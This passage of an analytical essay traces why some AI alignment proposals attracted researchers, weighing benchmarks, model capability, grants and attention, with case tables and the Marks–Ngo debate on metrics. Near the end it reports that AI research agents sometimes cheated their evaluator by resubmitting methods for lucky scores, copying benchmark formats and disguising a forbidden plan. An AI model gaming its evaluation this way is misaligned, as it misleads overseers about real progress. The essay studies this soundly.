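The theory group remained small. At the end of 2022 ARC said it would return a $1.25 million grant from the foundation of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Hilton took over leadership of ARC. The group kept publishing without a benchmark, but the work did not attract many more researchers as models became more capable. This favours the measurability explanation, though the unusual skills the mathematics demands may also have kept researchers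 away.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is a more extreme case. It is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason, including about itself and the world that contains it. Researchers pursued it mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of the field's best-known results, logical induction (2016), describes how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

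MIRI's researchers thought the basic concepts were too unclear to start with experiments. In a 2018 dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a flight to the Moon before anyone understood gravity or calculus. Launching more rockets would not tell the engineers where to aim. A benchmark would have the same problem, because writing an answer key for ideal reasoning requires the theory the researchers were trying to find. This is a good reason not to start with a score, but without one it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the field is advancing.

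MIRI's agent foundations team left in 2024 to continue independently, though money was not the main constraint. In 2021 MIRI had received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $15.6 million, the largest in its history. MIRI explained that AI capabilities had advanced rapidly and that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had supported the team, had become more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. Better models had therefore reduced support for this research, because its supporters thought less time remained.

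A related question eventually got a score in December 2024, when Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset for measuring how language models reason about decision theory. It covers Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles, in which someone's choice is linked to an earlier prediction of it. Some questions test whether a model can work out what a given theory of rational choice recommends, and more capable models tended to do better on these. Others ask which theory the model favours and have no agreed answer. The original problem was to determine which theory is right, and the dataset cannot measure that.

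### How comparable the cases are

Difficulty alone could explain part of the pattern. A student can run a weak-to-strong experiment in days, while a contribution to heuristic arguments or agent foundations may take months of mathematics and still produce nothing publishable. Such problems are also harder to turn into benchmarks, so the same difficulty may explain both why they have no score and why few researchers work on them.

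The proposals also differ in what support they received and how useful they were to companies. OpenAI released code and offered grants along with its weak-to-strong paper, and process supervision had the potential to make models better at mathematics. DeepMind backed the gridworlds, but they had no obvious commercial use in 2017, and agent foundations has no obvious commercial use now.

Comparing two groups at ARC holds some of these differences fixed. Alongside its theory group, ARC had a team led by Beth Barnes that tested whether language models could carry out dangerous tasks, such as acquiring resources on their own. The team became a separate nonprofit, METR, in 2023 and soon employed many more people than the theory group. Both groups began in the same small organisation when capable models were available, but only Barnes's team had tasks that a model could visibly pass or fail. The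 score was not the only difference between them, because AI companies and governments also wanted the team's test results for decisions about upcoming model releases.

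## Was it the score or the model that brought researchers back?

Before most of the revivals began, some researchers were already recommending benchmarks as a way to bring people into AI safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside drafted in 2022, argues that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants to popularise a new subfield has to define its metrics. Hendrycks had already helped create MMLU and MATH, the benchmarks that the first sandwiching study and OpenAI's process supervision study later used.

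Research on the wider field explains why this might work. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), beating the best previous result is a key factor in peer review, so a benchmark gives a newcomer a clear route to a publishable paper. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes how benchmark datasets shape the goals of research communities. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite evidence that research is concentrating on a few datasets, many from a small number of powerful institutions. These findings show that benchmarks influence which tasks machine-learning researchers choose, but they are weaker evidence that a benchmark can bring researchers to a problem they had ignored.

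Many benchmarks attract no researchers. Hendrycks and Woodside think this is because a benchmark's success depends on several properties whose effects multiply, so one bad property can ruin it. If four properties rate 0.9 out of 1 and a fifth rates 0.1, the product is about 0.07. They think a good benchmark has easy-to-use software, a clear floor and ceiling, a single headline number and a low starting score. It also has a few thousand test items, enough to detect a one-point improvement, and needs no human judges once it is finished.

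This list fits most of the cases. Weak-to-strong training had nearly all of these properties, and other groups took it up within two months. The 2022 sandwiching study had 100 questions per condition and needed hired participants, and it had few direct successors. Scores on the amplification puzzles started close to the ceiling, and the gridworlds offered no legitimate way to work directly on the hidden score. The main exception is the measurement tampering datasets, which had a ceiling, needed no human judges and left plenty of room for improvement on the harder tasks, yet few researchers competed on them. Hindsight may also make the list seem to fit better than it does, because it is easier to find flaws in a benchmark that is known to have failed.

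### Waiting for better models, and building them

The best evidence for the capability explanation is what the proposals' originators did next. *What just happened?*, a critical history whose writer joined OpenAI in 2021, describes amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, three similar oversight proposals from around 2018. Their originators then worked mostly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, first in toy environments and later with language models. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the debate and amplification papers, pushed to build larger models partly because he wanted one that could discuss human values with people. Geoffrey Irving recalled that when the models did not follow instructions, the team decided to make them stronger.

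The people who knew the proposals best therefore saw weak models as a major obstacle and spent years removing it, without needing a benchmark for oversight. Later events fit this view. Debate spread after GPT-4, work on lie detection grew once researchers had seen real models withhold information, and two projects returned to the gridworlds in 2026 because of language models. Even Hendrycks and Woodside advise keeping several benchmark ideas in mind, in case a new advance suddenly makes one feasible.

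The history's writer concludes, more harshly, that the oversight proposals were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering work their originators went on to do, and that this work hardly differed from what someone trying to make models more capable would have done. The account is openly polemical, and motives are hard to establish when the same experiment serves both alignment and capabilities. But it complicates the capability explanation, which treats better models as a development from outside alignment research. If alignment researchers helped to build those models, the same people and money may have produced both the models and the later return to the proposals.

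The capability explanation also fits some dates poorly. Researchers could have run a modest weak-to-strong experiment in 2020, and models that wrote out their reasoning existed before anyone released a large set of step labels. In both cases, other groups took up the work soon after the score appeared.

### Grants, jobs and attention

Money may have mattered as much as the score or the model. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, offered $10 million through *Superalignment Fast Grants* for research on aligning superhuman AI. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* noted that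 at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation.

The grants probably came too late to explain the first follow-ups to weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI announced them with the paper in mid-December 2023 and promised decisions within four weeks of the application deadline. A group that published in February 2024 had almost certainly started without the money, though it may have hoped for some. Grants could have paid for later papers, but the programme also covered scalable oversight, where close successors to the sandwiching study remained rare. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 prizes show that money can attract people even without a score, though most entrants did not form a lasting research community.

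Collin Burns also recruited researchers in person. On December 9, 2023, a few days before the weak-to-strong paper came out, he presented it to an audience of machine-learning researchers and ended with what he called a shameless pitch. He said the experiments needed little computing, were easy to repeat, and felt more like normal machine learning than any other alignment research he knew of. He added that whether a student can outperform its teacher was an interesting question in itself, and that there was plenty of easy progress to make. Only his last reason, that the problem was important, depended on alignment. He told the audience that he cared about the alignment motivation but that they did not have to.

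Burns's list is direct evidence of what the organisers thought would attract people, and most of the advantages on it come from having a cheap, familiar experiment with a score. It is less direct evidence of why anyone joined, because Burns also announced $7 million in grants and over $2 million in prizes in the same talk. OpenAI later moved the prize money into the grants programme.

Hiring by AI companies explains some of the founding papers. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, and the team's first paper was on weak-to-strong generalization. Burns had come to OpenAI from Berkeley, where he had led the work on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Hiring is a weaker explanation for the later work, because other groups went on publishing about weak-to-strong training for at least two years after OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

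The attention that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, may have interested more researchers in alignment, while scores may have influenced which topics they chose. The attention could have helped every alignment proposal, so if it had been enough, research without a score should have grown too. But the Alignment Research Center's theory group stayed small, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agent foundations team left the institute.

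Commercial value explains process supervision better than the other cases. Companies wanted models that were better at mathematics, and interest in step labels as the main training signal fell once rewards for final answers worked well. Commercial value does little to explain research on debates about science-fiction stories or on probes for hidden knowledge. Researchers may simply have liked some of these problems. In a 2022 forum post, Hendrycks called honest AI "a very easy sell to the ML community" and predicted that it would soon be less neglected, which proved right within a year. But he already knew of a forthcoming paper on separating true from false statements inside models, so his prediction does not show whether the idea's appeal or a first result attracted researchers.

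### Comparing the dates

The table lists the four dates for each case. Several are approximate, especially the date of the first capable model, which depends on how ambitious a version of the proposal is meant.

| Case | Proposal | First sufficiently capable model | First usable score | Wider uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds | November 2017 | 2017, for simple agents | November 2017 | Limited, mostly on side effects from 2019 |
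| Debate | May 2018 | March 2023 | April 2022 | November 2023 |
| Amplification | October 2018 | 2020–2021, for realistic tasks | October 2018, on puzzles | Very little on the puzzles |
| Sandwiching | March 2021 | 2020–2022 | November 2022 | July 2025, a few close successors |
| Latent-knowledge probes | December 2021 | 2019–2021, for the simplified problem | December 2022 | March 2023 |
| Test sets for false outputs | December 2021 | Before 2023, for the simplest tests | August 2023 | 2025 |
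| Process supervision | April 2022 | 2021 | May 2023 | December 2023 |
| Weak-to-strong training | December 2023 | By 2020, for a modest version | December 2023 | February 2024 |

For probes, process supervision and weak-to-strong training, suitable models existed at least a year before the score, and wider work on each began two to seven months after its score. The arrival of a capable model cannot explain that timing. For debate, the score came first. Its score for arguments in ordinary language appeared 11 months before GPT-4, and wider uptake began eight months after GPT-4.

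In all four cases, researchers took up the proposal within eight months of having both the model and the score. This suggests that they needed both, and that whichever arrived later determined the timing. But sandwiching had both by November 2022, and a close successor didn't appear for another 32 months. Uptake of the test sets for false outputs also took more than a year.

Researchers published four of the table's eight scores before the release of ChatGPT and four after it. Other groups took up three of the proposals within a year of the score, and all three belong to the later four. If all eight proposals had been equally likely to be taken up that quickly, all three would fall in the later half by chance one time in 14. This is some evidence that attention or better models brought researchers back, but it is weak because the cases share authors and ideas, and the later scores were also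 cheaper to use.

The comparison also favours proposals with a score, because it counts wider uptake only when other groups published their own results, and those are easiest to recognise when they use the same score. The table leaves out someone who spent 2022 thinking about the ELK report but published nothing, and a company that used an idea from debate in an internal system. An unscored proposal may therefore have had more influence than its dates suggest.

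### Conferences and citations

To some extent, scored work reached the main conferences more often than the original proposals, as we would expect if benchmarks help researchers to publish. The debate and amplification proposals circulated as preprints, and ELK appeared as a technical report. ICLR accepted the CCS paper for 2023 and OpenAI's process supervision paper for 2024. ICML 2024 accepted the weak-to-strong paper and Khan, Hughes and colleagues' study of debate, which won a best paper award.

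Having a score did not guarantee that a proposal would become a conference paper or gain influence. The 2022 sandwiching study had scores and reference results, but a bibliography from August 2026 still lists it as a preprint. The 2023 study in which people debated hidden stories also circulated as a preprint, although it reported the first clearly positive result with human debaters. Alignment researchers read and cite preprints and forum posts, so they could take up a proposal that no conference had accepted. Conference papers probably matter more for reaching people outside the field.

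Acceptance is also a noisy sign of what reviewers value. In 2014 the organisers of the conference now called NeurIPS had two committees independently judge the same tenth of the submissions. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of whether a benchmark helped. Reviews can show what reviewers objected to, but there are none for researchers who never submitted a paper.

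Citation counts have similar problems. Most papers that cite QuALITY, MMLU or MATH have nothing to do with oversight, because researchers use these datasets to test reading, knowledge and mathematics. A rise in citations after 2022 would also have to be compared with the growth of machine learning. If a proposal's citations double in two years while the number of papers in the field also doubles, its share of attention has not changed. A before-and-after comparison is impossible for weak-to-strong generalization, because the proposal and its score appeared on the same day. And citing a paper in an introduction takes almost no effort, so it is poor evidence that researchers returned to the original problem.

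### Did they return to the problem or to its score?

The table classifies 41 later works on three of the revived proposals by what they studied, which is more informative than how many there were. A work counts as addressing the original problem if it does more than improve, explain or apply the method on tasks with known answers.

| Proposal | Later works | Works on the original problem | Share |
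|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Process supervision | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Latent-knowledge probes | 8 | 6 | 75% |

For weak-to-strong training, the four are EleutherAI's replication, which discussed how to verify a student without correct answers; an analysis of whether the main methods can work in principle; a study of deception under weak supervision; and an attempt to combine the method with debate. The other 14 mostly offer better loss functions, proofs about when a student improves, or new applications. For process supervision, the two are DeepMind's MONA, which tries to prevent a system from learning multi-step tricks, and a project on checking laboratory protocols, whose outcomes take time to appear.

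These are rough estimates, and another reader might classify some of the papers differently. The works are not a random sample, and even if they were, 4 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share of about 6% to 48%. The difference between probes and the other two is still large enough to be interesting, and it has a plausible cause. The first probe result came with a disputed claim about what the probe had found. Raising the probe's accuracy could not settle the dispute, so critics had to ask the ELK report's question, whether the probe tracked truth or something else. Weak-to-strong training and process supervision began with less disputed results and a number that other people could improve.

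An audience member at Burns's talk asked how people will know whether the student has generalised as they intended if they cannot check the answers. Most of the later weak-to-strong papers leave this question open, and a researcher can raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) without addressing it. Burns suggested measuring how many different ways of generalising fit everything the model has been told. If several fit and make very different predictions, people should not trust the result. He considered this mostly a matter for future work.

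Critics of benchmarks expect this kind of drift. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites a description of benchmarking as an "epistemic monoculture" that favours some tasks and marginalises other goals. But the number of papers that address the original problem can grow even if their share is small. If a score brings in 18 papers and four of them address the original problem, those four may still be more than the proposal would have attracted without a score.

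### Safety scores that track general capability

A safety score can also rise without anyone having done safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow models' general ability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results on which the models differed most. They used this sum, which explained about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

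| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint from harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
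| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's stated opinion | −66.8% |

Two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so by this measure the first four tests in the table are capability benchmarks too. A company could train a larger model, report a higher score on one of them and present it as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so it is harder to improve that score just by building a larger model. Ren and colleagues found no reliable way to predict a benchmark's group from its description, and they recommend reporting the correlation for new safety benchmarks.

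QuALITY and GPQA are the main datasets for debate and sandwiching. Ren and colleagues measured how well models answer the questions in these datasets directly. They go further than their data when they conclude that many methods for scalable oversight are repackaged ways of improving general ability. A debate experiment keeps the models fixed and measures how much better a judge does with a debate than without one. Even if QuALITY only tests reading when a model takes it alone, it can still be useful for comparing two ways of helping a judge who can't see the story.

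Ren and colleagues make the same distinction in their analysis of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Across different models it correlates 95.5% with accuracy, because a model can improve its score by knowing more as well as by being better calibrated. They accept that the score can still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

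Ren and colleagues' criticism is stronger against claims that rest only on final accuracy, such as the claim that process supervision is safer because it solves more problems. They also observe that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean feedback on reasoning steps and better performance in mathematics. This supports the view that researchers came back to work on the score more than on the problem. They write that scalable oversight had gained ground at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but had seen "limited engagement" from the broader research community. That was 20 months after the first sandwiching score, which is some evidence against the idea that a score attracts outsiders.

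Benchmarks also direct attention towards failures that people have already described. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Only two looked for completely unforeseen behaviour. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result was the share of tests passed or failed, which gives a mild lapse the same weight as a disastrous one. Only 72 stated which risks they left out. The ELK report was about failures that people would not recognise even while looking at them, and a fixed list of known failures cannot cover those.

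### The dispute over a "numbers-go-up science"

Alignment researchers openly debated the value of scores in August 2025. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, began by comparing alignment with other areas of machine learning. People who design model architectures try to lower a model's prediction error, and those who work on efficiency try to raise its speed. Both groups know what their job is and whether they are succeeding, but alignment researchers often struggle to explain either.

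Sam Marks, who works at Anthropic, thought this lack of a metric hurt the field in several ways. Newcomers don't know what to work on, so the field is hard to grow. Nobody can tell whether debate or interpretability is working, so a few prominent people decide which directions look promising. Researchers often learn whether a project has succeeded only from how others receive the finished paper.

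Marks limited his solution to alignment auditing, in which an investigator looks for hidden problems in a model. Anthropic had built AI agents that carry out audits and had measured how often they succeeded with different tools. Marks proposed that a researcher's job should be to build tools that raise this success rate on a standard set of test models. For example, someone who studies the differences between two versions of a model would give their tool to an agent and see whether the agent found the planted problem more often. Marks acknowledged that this needed many more test models. At the time there was only one good environment for open-ended audits.

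Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He argued that great scientific advances introduce new concepts, and that nobody can choose the metric for judging them in advance. Before Darwin, it would have been very hard to say which open problems in biology a theory of evolution would solve. Ngo thought physicists would have lost most of their later progress if they had agreed after Galileo on a number to improve. He considered bad metrics worse than none because they mislead people. He wanted junior researchers to learn to judge ideas for themselves, and he thought their uncertainty about what to work on was appropriate in a field this confusing.

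Marks agreed with Ngo about bad metrics, but said he was defending one specific metric that he had reached after a good deal of technical work, not metrics in general. He wanted Ngo to explain what was wrong with it. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. His example was the atomic physicists of 1945, who convinced everyone by producing a larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

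The two agreed on more than their opening positions suggested, but the question remained whether anyone understands hidden misalignment well enough to build a test that represents it. Other commenters addressed that more directly. Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the measurement tampering datasets, supported the post but worried that the test models would differ too much from the future systems he feared most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so simply questioning them works well, but he did not expect it to work on those systems. Marks confirmed that good test models took a lot of work to build. He estimated that one had taken 8 to 12 months full-time, although he thought he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months.

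Fabien Roger doubted that auditing would progress by small steps. He expected most techniques to succeed on a given test model either nearly always or almost never. If so, raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% would matter less than finding a model on which every existing technique fails, and then finding a technique that clearly works on it.

On AuditBench, the 2026 set of test models with hidden behaviours, the best tool raised the agent's average success rate considerably. This looks like the gradual progress Marks had in mind, but the tool helped far more with models trained on documents than with models trained on conversations. A researcher who reported only the average could therefore miss that a tool had solved one kind of case, as Roger expected, while barely helping with the others.

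### Agents that need a benchmark

The measurability explanation applies most literally to AI agents that do research, because they improve whatever their evaluator scores. In August 2026 researchers working with Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, and said one reason was that many such failures already had public benchmarks. They contrasted these with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which they called hard to supervise.

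This contrast is striking because researchers had been publishing scores for both since 2022. Two of the three authors had also worked on the April 2026 experiment, which gave agents the weak-to-strong problem because its results could be graded. The two choices are compatible. Experimenters can grade weak-to-strong training only because they hold the correct answers, so a PGR measures performance on a stand-in for a problem that nobody can yet grade. A benchmark for sycophancy measures, at least roughly, the behaviour that developers want to remove.

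For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, sent it for scoring and shared the result with the others. On each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers calculated the share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed. They then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and 2% on a third would average 61% in the ordinary way, but its geometric mean is

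(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02)^(1/3) ≈ 0.25

An agent had to improve on every benchmark to get a high score. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged general ability. For each failure, they hid one benchmark from the agents.

The best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. It also reduced nearly all the failures in longer conversations with an automated auditor, and the gains on the hidden benchmarks carried over to larger models. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, whereas using several different benchmarks led to methods that worked more widely. This contrast gives some support to both sides of the dispute between Marks and Ngo.

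The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison. The people had up to eight hours to describe an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On some of the failures, every human idea scored zero, so the agents only had to score above zero.

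In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best model trained this way scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise this score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures, so the result doesn't show that the two models were almost equally well aligned overall.

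A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score through random variation. Others imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a detected case, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

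The same study appears on Anthropic's website under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner write there that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. But people chose the ten failures and wrote or approved the tests. A mistake in a test would affect every method the agents tried.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the computing for training. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for a single idea. At these prices, agents of this kind can make hundreds of attempts to address a failure in two days, but only if it has good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. They suggest training a model on earlier generations of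 AI systems to predict which failures will appear in the next, and building tools that turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into an evaluation.
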